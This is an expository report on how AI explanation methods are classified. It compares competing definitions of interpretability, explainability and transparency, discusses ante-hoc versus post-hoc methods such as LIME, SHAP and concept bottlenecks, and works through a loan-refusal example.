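# How AI explanation methods are classified: properties, use cases and the terms for them

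## What an explanation method is, and what interpretability, explainability and transparency mean

An AI explanation method is a procedure that helps a person understand why an AI model gives the outputs it gives. The field that develops these methods is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the abbreviation to a 2004 paper and the idea to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed AI systems that would reason in a formal language so that people could follow and correct them. The field did not grow quickly until the late 2010s. By then, neural networks had become the leading systems, and nobody could read their workings in that way. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had also promoted the subject, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May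 2018, had raised the prospect of a right to an explanation.

As explanation methods multiplied, so did schemes for classifying them. Schwalbe and Finzel built theirs from more than 50 earlier surveys. Such schemes are appealing because a reader should be able to tell what a method is good for from a few facts about how it works.

### A refused loan

Suppose that someone applies to a bank for a loan and the bank uses a model to assess the application. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function f_θ(x) that turns an input x into a prediction, where θ stands for the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. Here x is the application, and its entries are the input features: the average age of the applicant's accounts (two years), the debt ratio (45%),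 the number of late payments (two) and the number of accounts in good standing (five). These resemble the features that Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, lists for the credit scores of the American company FICO. Software trained the model by adjusting θ until the function's outputs fitted the bank's records of past loans. For this application the model outputs 0.71, an estimated 71% chance of repayment. The bank refuses the loan because it lends only at 0.80 or above.

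With some models, it is easy to find out why they produced a particular output. Lipton reports that FICO trains its models by logistic regression and names interpretability as a motive for the choice. In logistic regression, every feature has a weight and the score depends on the weighted sum, so a bank employee could see from the weights what lowered a particular score. A neural network with a million parameters can't be read this way. Anyone with access can look at every parameter, but no single one corresponds to a reason.

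People call such a model a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two kinds. The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary, so that outsiders never see it. A model can be one kind without being the other. If the bank keeps a short scoring formula secret, the applicant can't see how it works, but the bank understands it easily. A huge neural network is a black box to everyone, including its owner, even if the owner publishes every parameter.

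Not every model needs explaining. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of postal code sorting, which computers do without anybody asking for reasons. They suppose that people don't ask for explanations when errors have minor consequences or when long use has shown that the system works. In their account, the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, which means that the formal problem the engineers wrote down leaves out something that matters to the people involved. Lipton had reached nearly the same view, attributing the demand for interpretability to the gap between a model's training objective and the harm its use can cause. The loan model's training objective, for example, rewarded accurate prediction of repayment. It didn't include the bank's duty to avoid discrimination or the applicant's wish to know what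 to change. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which the figure of 71% expresses and which statisticians know how to handle.

In Schwalbe and Finzel's terms, the explanandum is whatever needs explaining, the explanator is the component that provides the explanation, and the explainee is whoever receives it. Other authors call the explanator an explainer, an XAI method or an explainability method. From here on, "explanation method" stands for all of these, and "explanation" means what the method produces.

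The explanandum might be this one refusal, the model's treatment of everyone with young accounts, or the model's behaviour as a whole. The refusal also depended on more than the model. Schwalbe and Finzel count the processing before and after a model as part of the AI system, and here the step after the model is the bank's threshold. A bank with a threshold of 0.70 would have approved the same application with the same score, so an explanation of the score does not fully explain the refusal.

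The explainee matters just as much, because a loan officer, an auditor, a developer and the applicant bring different knowledge to the same list of numbers. Schwalbe and Finzel also allow for explainees that are other programs. Zhong (2026) concludes in *GFGE* that extracting evidence about a model with software does not by itself make anyone understand anything. Whether the recipient understands is an empirical question. So the words "helps a person understand" in the definition of an explanation method describe the method's purpose and do not guarantee its success.

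### The methods that recur

Seven approaches recur throughout the literature, and each would give the applicant something different.

A decision tree is a model in the form of a flowchart. Each node compares a feature with a threshold, and the branches lead down to an output. For example, a tree might refuse a loan if the applicant's debt ratio is above 40% and they have made more than one late payment. The distinction between explanandum and explanator doesn't quite fit a decision tree, because the tree is both. Schwalbe and Finzel class such models as inherently interpretable, meaning that no further method is needed to explain them, provided the structure is not too complex for the person who has to understand it. Lipton argues that a deep enough tree, or a linear model with enough features, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

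The remaining six work on a model that already exists. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of one input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. If an applicant scores 0.71 and the average is 0.88, SHAP divides the difference of −0.17 among the features. It might assign −0.10 to the debt ratio, −0.08 to the late payments, −0.02 to the age of the accounts and +0.03 to the accounts in good standing. Integrated gradients, made for neural networks, moves in small steps from a neutral baseline input to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. All three methods produce a feature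 attribution, which is a score for how much each input feature contributed.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) explains a network's output using concepts that need not be input features. A person supplies examples of a concept, such as applicants with seasonal work. The method finds the direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes those examples from others, then measures how often moving the activity in that direction would raise the output.

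A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have produced a different output. For example, the score would have reached 0.80 if the debt ratio had been 35% and everything else had stayed the same. Influence functions estimate how the output would change if one past loan in the training data had counted for less in training, and so identify the past loans that lowered the score most.

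Practitioners use these methods far less evenly than this list suggests. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language technology. Eight had used SHAP-based methods, seven LIME and six a gradient-based method such as integrated gradients. Every interviewee had used SHAP or LIME. A few mentioned other methods, such as decision trees, mostly as a supplement.

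### What the design shows, and what only a test can show

Classifying an explanation method a priori means sorting it by properties that follow from its design, before anyone runs it on a model. For example, a reader can tell from a description of LIME that it requires only a model's inputs and outputs, not its parameters (a trait Schwalbe and Finzel call portability), and that it explains one output at a time (which concerns locality, in their terms). Schwalbe and Finzel consider complete knowledge of such traits necessary for choosing a method, because users can list them as requirements, such as working without access to the model's internals or conveying only a small amount of information.

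Other properties depend on the model, the data, the settings and the person as well as the procedure, so somebody has to measure them. For LIME, they include whether its scores reflect what the particular model does, whether nearly identical applicants get similar scores, and whether the applicants understand those scores.

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify ways of evaluating explanations by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded test, users do their actual work with the explanations. For example, lawyers might use them to examine possible discrimination in lending, while the experimenter checks whether they find more of it. Explanations written by humans serve as an important baseline. Such tests are slow and expensive, so researchers often use human-grounded tests, in which lay people perform a simplified task. A participant might see an input and an explanation and have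 to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Or the participant might also see the output and have to say what would need to change to produce a different one. A functionally-grounded test involves no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features they mention. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of test most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy.

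Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and it has caused more argument than any other measured property. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one case in ten, and an applicant cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

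This is a good argument against surrogate models, the simple models that researchers fit to imitate complex ones, but it applies less well to explanations with narrower claims. A counterfactual explanation is only the claim that one changed input yields a different output, which anyone who can run the model can quickly check. Such an explanation can be correct and still be useless to the applicant.

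The distinction between design and test is also not perfectly clean. Faithfulness normally has to be measured, but a decision tree that serves as its own explanation is faithful by construction. SHAP's scores add up to the shortfall by design, so this doesn't need to be tested. LIME creates its altered copies at random, so we know from its design that two runs on the same application can disagree, but we have to run it to find out how much they disagree on the bank's model.

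Doshi-Velez and Kim propose links between a priori properties and usefulness, but they label these links hypotheses and ask for experiments. They suggest that an account of a whole model may suit scientific understanding or the detection of bias, while an account of a single decision may suit someone who needs that decision justified, such as a rejected loan applicant. Zhong gives a similar warning about a framework for describing how methods produce explanations. Placing a method in the framework does not establish that its explanations are faithful or that anybody understands them. The 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations that reflect what the model really does and that others can easily follow, but only four found the methods they used sufficient for their purposes.

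### Interpretability as one idea or several

We have almost entirely avoided the words interpretability, explainability and transparency so far because authors disagree about what each one means, even though they are the most common words in the field.

Discussions of these terms usually start with Lipton's paper. Lipton observed that many researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that the term was ill-defined and that interpretability "is not a monolithic concept". Lipton divided it into two families of ideas. Transparency concerns how the model works, and Lipton divides it further into levels. Post-hoc explanation concerns what else a person can learn from a trained model, without necessarily seeing its mechanism. Lipton illustrates the difference with human decision-makers. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, and we may find them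 informative, but they don't show how the officer's brain works. Humans are therefore interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, if at all. Lipton adds that the division is convenient rather than absolute, since some post-hoc techniques are meant to recover the meaning of a model's parameters, which is a matter of transparency.

Doshi-Velez and Kim preferred a single broad definition of interpretability, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". They took the core of this definition from a dictionary and admitted that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. Because the definition includes the word "explain", it leaves little room for a separate property called explainability. Its breadth has made it popular, but also means that a model may count as interpretable because of an explanation that another program produced.

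Rudin objects to this. For Rudin, designers make a model interpretable by constraining its form so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the domain. For example, a credit model might use only a few features, or be designed so that an extra late payment can never raise the score. Explainable machine learning, by contrast, keeps the black box and adds a second model to imitate it. Rudin's distinction therefore depends on whether the explanation comes from the model itself or from a second model, not on what the explanation contains or whether anyone finds it clear.

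Schwalbe and Finzel, drawing mainly on work by Bruckert and colleagues and by Páez, arrange the words by how much each demands:

- Explicability means only that a person can inspect the properties of a system.
- Explainability goes a step further and makes the model, its context or the evidence for a decision accessible in a form that a human can understand.
- Transparency requires that a human understand mechanistically how the algorithm behaves.
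- Interpretability adds an understanding of the model's purpose.
- Comprehensibility also requires interactivity: the person can explore the model step by step or correct it.

Under this scheme, a bank that releases its network's parameters achieves explicability but little else. The scheme also reverses part of Lipton's, which treats transparency as one way for a model to be interpretable. For Schwalbe and Finzel, a model is transparent but not interpretable to a person who follows every step of the computation but does not know what the score is for.

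In physics, Gambhir and colleagues use interpretability to refer to a model's structure and explainability to refer to its scientific content, meaning the possibility of connecting what the model has learned with existing knowledge of the domain. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, is equally interpretable whatever value the gravitational constant has, because its form stays the same. On their definitions, a person must interpret some part of a model before connecting that part to existing knowledge, so they conclude that models that are explainable but not interpretable do not, in general, exist. In Rudin's sense, however, a black box with an explanation attached is explainable but not interpretable, and Rudin's complaint is that there are far too many such models. The two papers define the terms differently but do not disagree about any fact here.

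### How and why change places

The sharpest conflict between definitions involves NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for organisations that build or use AI. In this chapter, transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

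Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023) reverse these meanings in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of 410 articles. They relate explainability to why a model makes its decisions and interpretability to how it makes them. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) cite them and adopt the same usage in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, as part of a set of formal definitions meant to remove ambiguity.

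The reversal extends from the question words to the role of each term. NIST describes explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and values it for debugging and monitoring. Ali and colleagues give that role to interpretability, which lets developers look into the decision process, while explainability serves the end user. Their definitions are not entirely consistent, though. Their definition of explainability also includes revealing a model's decision-making mechanisms and describing its inner workings in human terms, which both seem close to "how". *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision-making, agrees with NIST on at least interpretability, which it describes as answering "why?" about an output. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording may change.

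The confusion is perhaps unsurprising. If the applicant asks why the score was 0.71, a complete account of how the model computed it is one correct answer. The applicant probably wanted a different answer, but that depends on what they need to know, which the words "how" and "why" don't reliably indicate.

Dhaini and colleagues asked 15 people who use these methods at work to define interpretability and explainability. Seven considered the words interchangeable. Ten tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, and ten tied explainability to the model's outputs and decisions. Only eight people distinguished the two words, so at least two of those who called them interchangeable must still have given interpretability the narrower, technical sense. Some interviewees therefore seem to make a distinction in practice that they don't make when asked. The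 academics varied more in their terminology than the industry practitioners did.

The sample is small, and the paper is slightly inconsistent about who was interviewed. The description of the interviewees lists ten from industry and five from universities, while the discussion of limitations lists nine and six. The paper warns against generalising from the counts, but the answers suggest that this professional community's use of the terms is closer to Ali and colleagues' than to NIST's.

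The loan makes the differences concrete. Take two statements: "every score is a weighted sum of four features, with these weights" and "this application fell short mainly because of its debt ratio". Applied to them, the definitions give these labels:

| Source of the definition | How the model computes every score | Why this application fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | interpretability | interpretability |
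| Lipton | interpretability, by way of transparency | interpretability, by way of post-hoc explanation if a separate method supplied the reason |
| NIST | explainability | interpretability |
| Ali and colleagues | interpretability | explainability |
| Most interviewees of Dhaini and colleagues | interpretability | explainability |
| Gambhir and colleagues | interpretability | interpretability; explainability once someone connects the reason with knowledge about lending |

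### Transparency as understanding and as disclosure

Transparency also has two meanings, one based on understanding and the other on disclosure. Lipton, and Schwalbe and Finzel, call a model transparent when a person can understand its mechanism. NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. That information goes well beyond the model to include the training data, the intended uses, and who decided to deploy the system and when.

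Recent surveys use "transparency" in both senses, and one seems to use both at once. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of how to trace the data behind large language models, emphasizes disclosure, where the developer publishes the model's parameters and users can observe the rest of the system, such as its filters and its calls to other tools. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats transparency as a property of a system and its governance, and cites Lipton along with European and American regulators for this. NIST's sense is close to that one, but Lipton's differs because everything he lists under transparency concerns the model, its components or its training algorithm.

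*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) goes further than either camp by proposing that a transparent system be accessible and understandable to people without a technical background. It names interpretability and explainability as the two critical components of transparency, but its definitions of them require only that experts in the relevant domain can understand the outputs or the reasons for them. A system that only a bank's credit analysts can understand could therefore meet both definitions without being transparent.

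In the loan example, a bank that releases its neural network with full documentation is transparent in the sense of disclosure, but the applicant understands no more than before. If another bank uses a five-line decision tree and keeps it secret, the model is fully transparent in Lipton's sense, but nobody outside the bank can benefit. A law that required only "transparency" would leave it unclear which bank had complied.

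### One word or two

Rudin makes a serious case for keeping interpretability and explainability strictly apart, using an example from criminal justice. COMPAS is a proprietary model that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin replies that this doesn't follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the available data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that never uses it. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and it may well not depend on race beyond those correlations. The linear model could match nearly all of COMPAS's predictions and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculates them. Rudin partly blames the word "explanation", which leads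 people to assume they are learning what the model computed, whereas "summary of predictions" would be less misleading.

The distinction between the two terms also matters to lawyers, because regulators will use them to impose duties. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* argues that the law should therefore draw explicit boundaries between them, even though researchers have not agreed on universal definitions. *Tracing the Data Trail* reports a growing tendency across disciplines to distinguish the terms more precisely.

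One argument for treating the terms as synonyms is that many researchers already do. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that researchers frequently use interpretability, transparency and explainability interchangeably, and that different disciplines stress different aspects. Zhong finds three positions in the literature. Some researchers treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability, some hold that explainable models are interpretable by default but interpretable models are not necessarily explainable, and some draw no distinction. Dhaini and colleagues document the confusion and call for shared definitions, but still use "explainability" for both ideas in the rest of their paper.

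A better reason than custom is that a distinction helps only if readers share it, and works that distinguish the terms don't all do so in the same way. In 2026, for example, *Tracing the Data Trail* defined interpretability as a quality that designers typically build into a model and that lets people reason about its behaviour without auxiliary tools. Gambhir and colleagues, writing in the same year, recognised a post-hoc kind of interpretability, which analysts obtain by applying techniques to an existing model. A reader who applied either definition to the other work would misunderstand it, and a reader trained on NIST's framework would misunderstand Ali and colleagues.

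Rudin is right that a person who receives an explanation ought to know whether it is the model's own computation or an approximation of it. The terms "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" can mark this difference, and the literature uses them more consistently than "interpretability" and "explainability", which now have too many meanings. An ante-hoc explanation comes from the way its designers built the model, while a post-hoc explanation comes from a method that someone applies to the model after training. Labelling every post-hoc explanation as post-hoc would achieve most of what Rudin wants, and NIST, the physicists and the survey writers would not have to agree on definitions of interpretability and explainability.

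In the rest of this report, interpretability and explainability both mean the degree to which a person can understand why a model gives its outputs. Where an author's argument depends on a difference between the two terms, the difference is spelled out. Transparency means the disclosure of information about a system, except in discussions of Lipton's scheme, where it has Lipton's meaning of understanding how a model works.

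## Explanations built into a model and explanations added afterwards

Almost every scheme for classifying explanation methods separates explanations that come with a model (ante-hoc) from those added later (post-hoc). *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers that propose or discuss such schemes, and this division is one of the few things they have in common. If a bank used logistic regression to decide on loans, the model's weights would be an ante-hoc explanation of a refusal, while SHAP scores for a neural network would be post-hoc.

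An ante-hoc explanation of this kind always matches the model's calculation because it is that calculation. People may still be unable to follow it, and Lipton distinguished three senses in which a person might do so.

### Lipton's three levels of transparency

Suppose that the bank's logistic regression first computes

s = 3.0 + 0.10 × (age of accounts) − 0.05 × (debt ratio) − 0.40 × (late payments) + 0.15 × (accounts in good standing)

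and then turns s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For our applicant, s = 3.0 + 0.2 − 2.25 − 0.8 + 0.75 = 0.9, which gives 0.71.

A model has simulatability if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practice, someone with the input and the parameters could work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. A person with a pocket calculator could do this for the bank's formula, but not for a version with a thousand features. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, though human cognition is so limited that people's estimates might differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

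Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. The weight −0.05 means that each extra percentage point of debt lowers s by 0.05. A formula with a thousand features could meet this requirement, while a short one would fail if its inputs were anonymous or heavily processed. Lipton warns against relying too heavily on such interpretations, because weights depend on which other features the model has. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age or a weak immune system.

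Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data, which would reassure a bank that retrains its model every quarter. Nobody can guarantee this for deep networks. Schwalbe and Finzel consider algorithmic transparency the weakest level of transparency, since a person may understand the mathematics of training but be unable to follow the resulting model.

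A model can meet one level without meeting the others, so researchers assign different models to different levels. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, lists decision trees under simulatability, linear models under decomposability and k-nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency. Lipton used the levels to dispute the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. A linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match a network's accuracy, and it then loses decomposability, while the network can work with raw features that people recognise.

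### Four ways to get an explanation

Schwalbe and Finzel divide the options more finely than "before" and "after":

- An **intrinsically interpretable** model needs no further method. K-nearest neighbours, for example, finds the k past applications most similar to the new one and predicts the majority outcome. Those applications are the explanation.
- A **blended** model joins a readable part to an unreadable one. In a Logic Tensor Network, a neural network judges how far a statement is true, and logical rules constrain its judgements. A person can read the rules but not how the network reached a judgement.
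- A **self-explaining** model outputs an explanation along with its prediction. ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing patches of it with typical patches, and can report that a bird is a sparrow because its beak resembles the beaks of other sparrows.
- A **post-hoc** method leaves the model alone and derives an explanation from a helper model, such as the weighted sum that LIME fits.

The self-explaining category is the least uniform. ProtoPNet's similarity scores help determine its classification. Schwalbe and Finzel also include a system in which a text generator, trained alongside an image classifier, writes a justification from the classifier's features and prediction. This explanation is built in, but the classifier doesn't use it, so it could be wrong in the same ways as a post-hoc explanation. The written reasoning of language models raises a similar problem.

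A concept bottleneck model is a self-explaining model that computes f(x) = g(c(x)), where c predicts a set of concepts that people have named and g predicts the final output from those concepts alone. For example, a bank's model might estimate "stable income" and "rising debts" from an applicant's statements, then combine the two estimates in a weighted sum. The weights fully explain the second step, but not how the network estimated whether the income was stable.

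### Where the synonyms part

Authors use "post-hoc" fairly consistently, but its opposite has many names. "Intrinsic" and "inherent" are usually synonyms of "ante-hoc", and "glass-box" and "white-box" are informal opposites of "black box". Some authors also use "white-box" for post-hoc methods that rely on a model's internals, so it is best avoided.

"Interpretable by design" is also ambiguous. Schwalbe and Finzel give it as another name for blended models. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, apply it to any model whose explanation is part of the predictor, including models that are readable throughout.

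*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) distinguishes "ante-hoc" from "inherently interpretable" models. A linear model is inherently interpretable because it needs no special design to make it so. A concept bottleneck model is ante-hoc but not inherently interpretable, because its designers had to take deliberate steps to make a network explainable. Many authors ignore this difference.

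Speith prefers "ante-hoc" to the synonym "transparent model design" because a deep network with published weights could count as transparent even though hardly anyone would understand it. This objection applies only if "transparent" means that the model's details are disclosed.

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) divides methods into passive and active. A passive method starts from a trained network, while an active one changes the network's architecture or training to make it more interpretable. This division resembles the one between post-hoc and ante-hoc methods, except that some active methods still need a separate explanation procedure. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method. A common test of a word's importance to a language model's output is to delete the word and see whether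 the output changes. Ordinary models are not trained on text with missing words, so the output may change merely because the input is unusual. Researchers can make the test reliable by training a model to handle such gaps, but they still need another program to find the important words. Madsen and colleagues conclude that this approach is neither intrinsic nor post-hoc.

Two questions therefore hide behind one distinction: where the explanation comes from, and whether anyone changed the model to get it.

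| | Model built in the ordinary way | Model changed to make it explainable |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation comes from the model's own computation** | Logistic regression (ante-hoc, and inherently interpretable for Mumuni and Mumuni) | Concept bottleneck model (ante-hoc and active) |
| **Explanation comes from a separate procedure** | SHAP on an ordinary network (post-hoc and passive) | Word deletion on a model trained for it (active, but not ante-hoc) |

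### Four hard cases

A balanced decision tree with 4,095 nodes makes only 11 comparisons for any one applicant. A person could check a single refusal in a minute but could never take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests simulatability may have two subtypes, one for the size of the model and one for the length of a single computation. Zhang and colleagues consider even a deep tree interpretable, in the way that the source code of Linux is. Speith thinks such models may become black boxes and need post-hoc methods.

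Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, call a large decision tree transparent but not interpretable, and point out that a program can extract short rules from it or find a counterfactual by comparing neighbouring leaves. The program runs after the tree is built, but its results are guaranteed to be true of the model because they come from the tree's structure. The tree therefore remains ante-hoc at any size, but it becomes harder to understand as it grows, and how hard depends on the reader. Even small trees can mislead, since people tend to assume that the feature at the top is the most important.

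Many neural networks compute **attention weights**, which set how much each intermediate representation contributes to the next step. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* classifies them as intrinsic because the model computes them on the way to its output. The weights are an ante-hoc account of one step in the computation. They are not reliable scores for the importance of each word, although people often read them that way. Madsen and colleagues explain that in the classic models, a black-box network has already mixed information between words before attention is applied, so a high weight at one word's position may reflect information from another.

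**A concept bottleneck added by fine-tuning.** To make a Semantic Bottleneck Network, engineers take a trained network, insert a layer in which each dimension stands for a concept, and train a new final part on top of it. Schwalbe and Finzel describe this as more of a post-hoc approach but list it under self-explaining models. Both descriptions are reasonable because there are two networks. The explanation is built into the new network but doesn't explain the old one, which may have given different outputs for different reasons. If a bank refused an applicant based on the old network's output, it can't justify that refusal with concepts from the new network.

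**TracIn.** This method estimates how much a past loan z influenced the model's treatment of a new case z′. Engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. TracIn then computes

Σ η_t ∇ℓ(θ_t, z) · ∇ℓ(θ_t, z′)

over the checkpoints, where θ_t are the saved parameters, η_t is the size of the training steps at that point and ℓ measures the model's error. The product is positive when a training step on z would also have reduced the error on z′. Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, asks whether a method that draws on the training process is intrinsic or post-hoc. By both questions in the table above it is post-hoc, because a separate procedure produces the scores and the model would have been the same without them. But somebody has to plan for it. A bank that saved no checkpoints can't apply TracIn to its finished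 model.

### Does "post-hoc" mean two things?

Søgaard, who examined ten taxonomies, objects more generally that any taxonomy is inconsistent if it uses both the distinction between built-in and post-hoc explanations and the one between local and global methods, because "post-hoc" then has two meanings. A local method explains one output, so it is post-hoc in the sense that it comes after inference, the step in which the model processes an input. A global method describes the model as a whole and is post-hoc in the sense that it comes after training, often with a training phase of its own.

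Søgaard is right that the word "after" needs a reference point, but its two meanings, after training and after inference, are less separate than the argument requires. Nobody can run LIME on the applicant's refusal without a trained model. Local methods come after both training and inference, so "after training" covers local and global methods. Sokol and Vogt argue instead that the two categories differ in the source of an explanation's information, not in when someone generates it. On that view, a post-hoc method takes a fixed model and builds its explanation from something outside the model's own computation, such as a surrogate. This definition is the same whether the method explains one output or all of them.

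Another of Søgaard's examples, the probe, is harder to classify. A probe is a small classifier that detects some property in a network's internal activity. Researchers normally train it after the network, but they could train the two together for the last round of training or the last ten. If they also use the probe's errors to adjust the network, the network is partly built to be explained, and it is not obvious how much joint training would make the explanation ante-hoc. I think this shows that the distinction is not sharp, though it doesn't make SHAP hard to classify.

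### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Ante-hoc explanations can't misrepresent the model, but the usual argument for using post-hoc ones instead is that interpretable models are less accurate. Speith describes this trade-off as well known. Mumuni and Mumuni also accept it, though they add that simple models do well on simple problems.

Rudin rejects the trade-off for most high-stakes decisions, and argues that explaining black boxes instead of replacing them perpetuates bad practice. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, offers a mathematical reason. The Rashomon effect, named by the statistician Leo Breiman, is the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. Rudin's argument runs as follows:

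1. Many outcomes are noisy. Two applicants with identical files may differ in whether they repay, because one of them loses a job.
2. Noise makes complex models generalise worse, which pushes analysts towards simpler classes of model.
3. Within those classes, a larger share of the models perform about equally well.
4. If the set of good models is large enough, and simple functions can approximate complex ones, then some of the good models are simple.

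Rudin saw this in practice when predicting manhole fires in New York. No complex method beat logistic regression, and engineers helped correct the data because they could read the logistic model. Rudin doesn't extend the argument to image recognition or language, where the input nearly determines the right answer and complex networks dominate.

The argument makes it likely that a simple, accurate model exists, but it doesn't guarantee that current software will find one, or that "about equally well" means no loss of accuracy. Benchmarks suggest that some accuracy is usually lost. The strongest interpretable models for tables include explainable boosting machines, which replace each weight in a formula like the bank's with a curve, so that a third late payment can count for more than the first. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, the best version of this method had a rating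 of 1,292, against 1,569 for the leader, a neural network. The ratings work as in chess, and according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a gap of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. The gap of 277 therefore implies that the network would win about 83% of comparisons. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14.4% less error than the explainable boosting machine and 6.4% less than the leading network.

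Black-box models have improved since then. Tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance that can make predictions from a new table without further training, lead the rankings in *TabAbax* (2026). But interpretable models can borrow from them. Eisenberg and colleagues fit a linear model to a foundation model's predictions, then correct it for each new case with a second linear model fitted to similar past cases. The combined weights produce the prediction, so they explain it exactly. Over 386 evaluations, this method was only 1.1 percentage points behind the foundation model, and it beat CatBoost, a popular black-box method, in 266 of them. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't show how the features influenced the choice of similar cases or the weights themselves. An applicant refused a loan would learn the exact formula used, but that formula would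 have been fitted partly to a black box's predictions.

Other recent evidence is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which black-box ensembles were more accurate than interpretable models by a limited margin, and another, on public policy, that found no direct trade-off. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train. They compared interpretable methods only with one another, so their results don't show whether black boxes are more accurate.

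Language models show a trade-off between built-in interpretability and capability. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The parts needed for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks with a similar training loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is close to Lipton's decomposability. However, forcing more weights to zero makes a model less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that interpretability is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and that this kind of training takes substantially more computation.

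So for data like the bank's, using an interpretable model probably lowers accuracy a little and sometimes not at all, while for language it still lowers accuracy a lot. Rudin has proposed that anyone who wants to use a black box for a high-stakes decision should first have to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. Given the benchmark results, much would depend on how a regulator defined "similar". *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) more modestly advises starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity.

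### What each category is held to suit

Most authors recommend ante-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions about people, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) repeats Rudin's concern that post-hoc ones may be unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues suggest post-hoc explanations where someone can check the result independently. In drug discovery, for example, an explanation that points to the wrong part of a molecule leads to a failed experiment, which soon reveals the error.

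Madsen and colleagues report that, despite this advice, companies mostly use post-hoc explanations, even for assessing loans, because they buy general-purpose models and lack the expertise to build competitive interpretable ones. Post-hoc methods are also the only option for someone who must examine a black-box model already in use and can't replace it.

The choice of explanation also depends on its audience. Sokol and Vogt note that an ante-hoc explanation takes the form of the model, which may suit only engineers and domain experts. A post-hoc method can present its explanation in a form chosen for the recipient. Our applicant might learn more from a counterfactual than from the bank's whole formula, although the formula is the more complete explanation. With an interpretable model, the bank can offer both. The counterfactual could be that lowering the debt ratio to 35% raises s from 0.9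 to 1.4 and the score from 0.71 to 0.80.

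## How much access to the model a method needs

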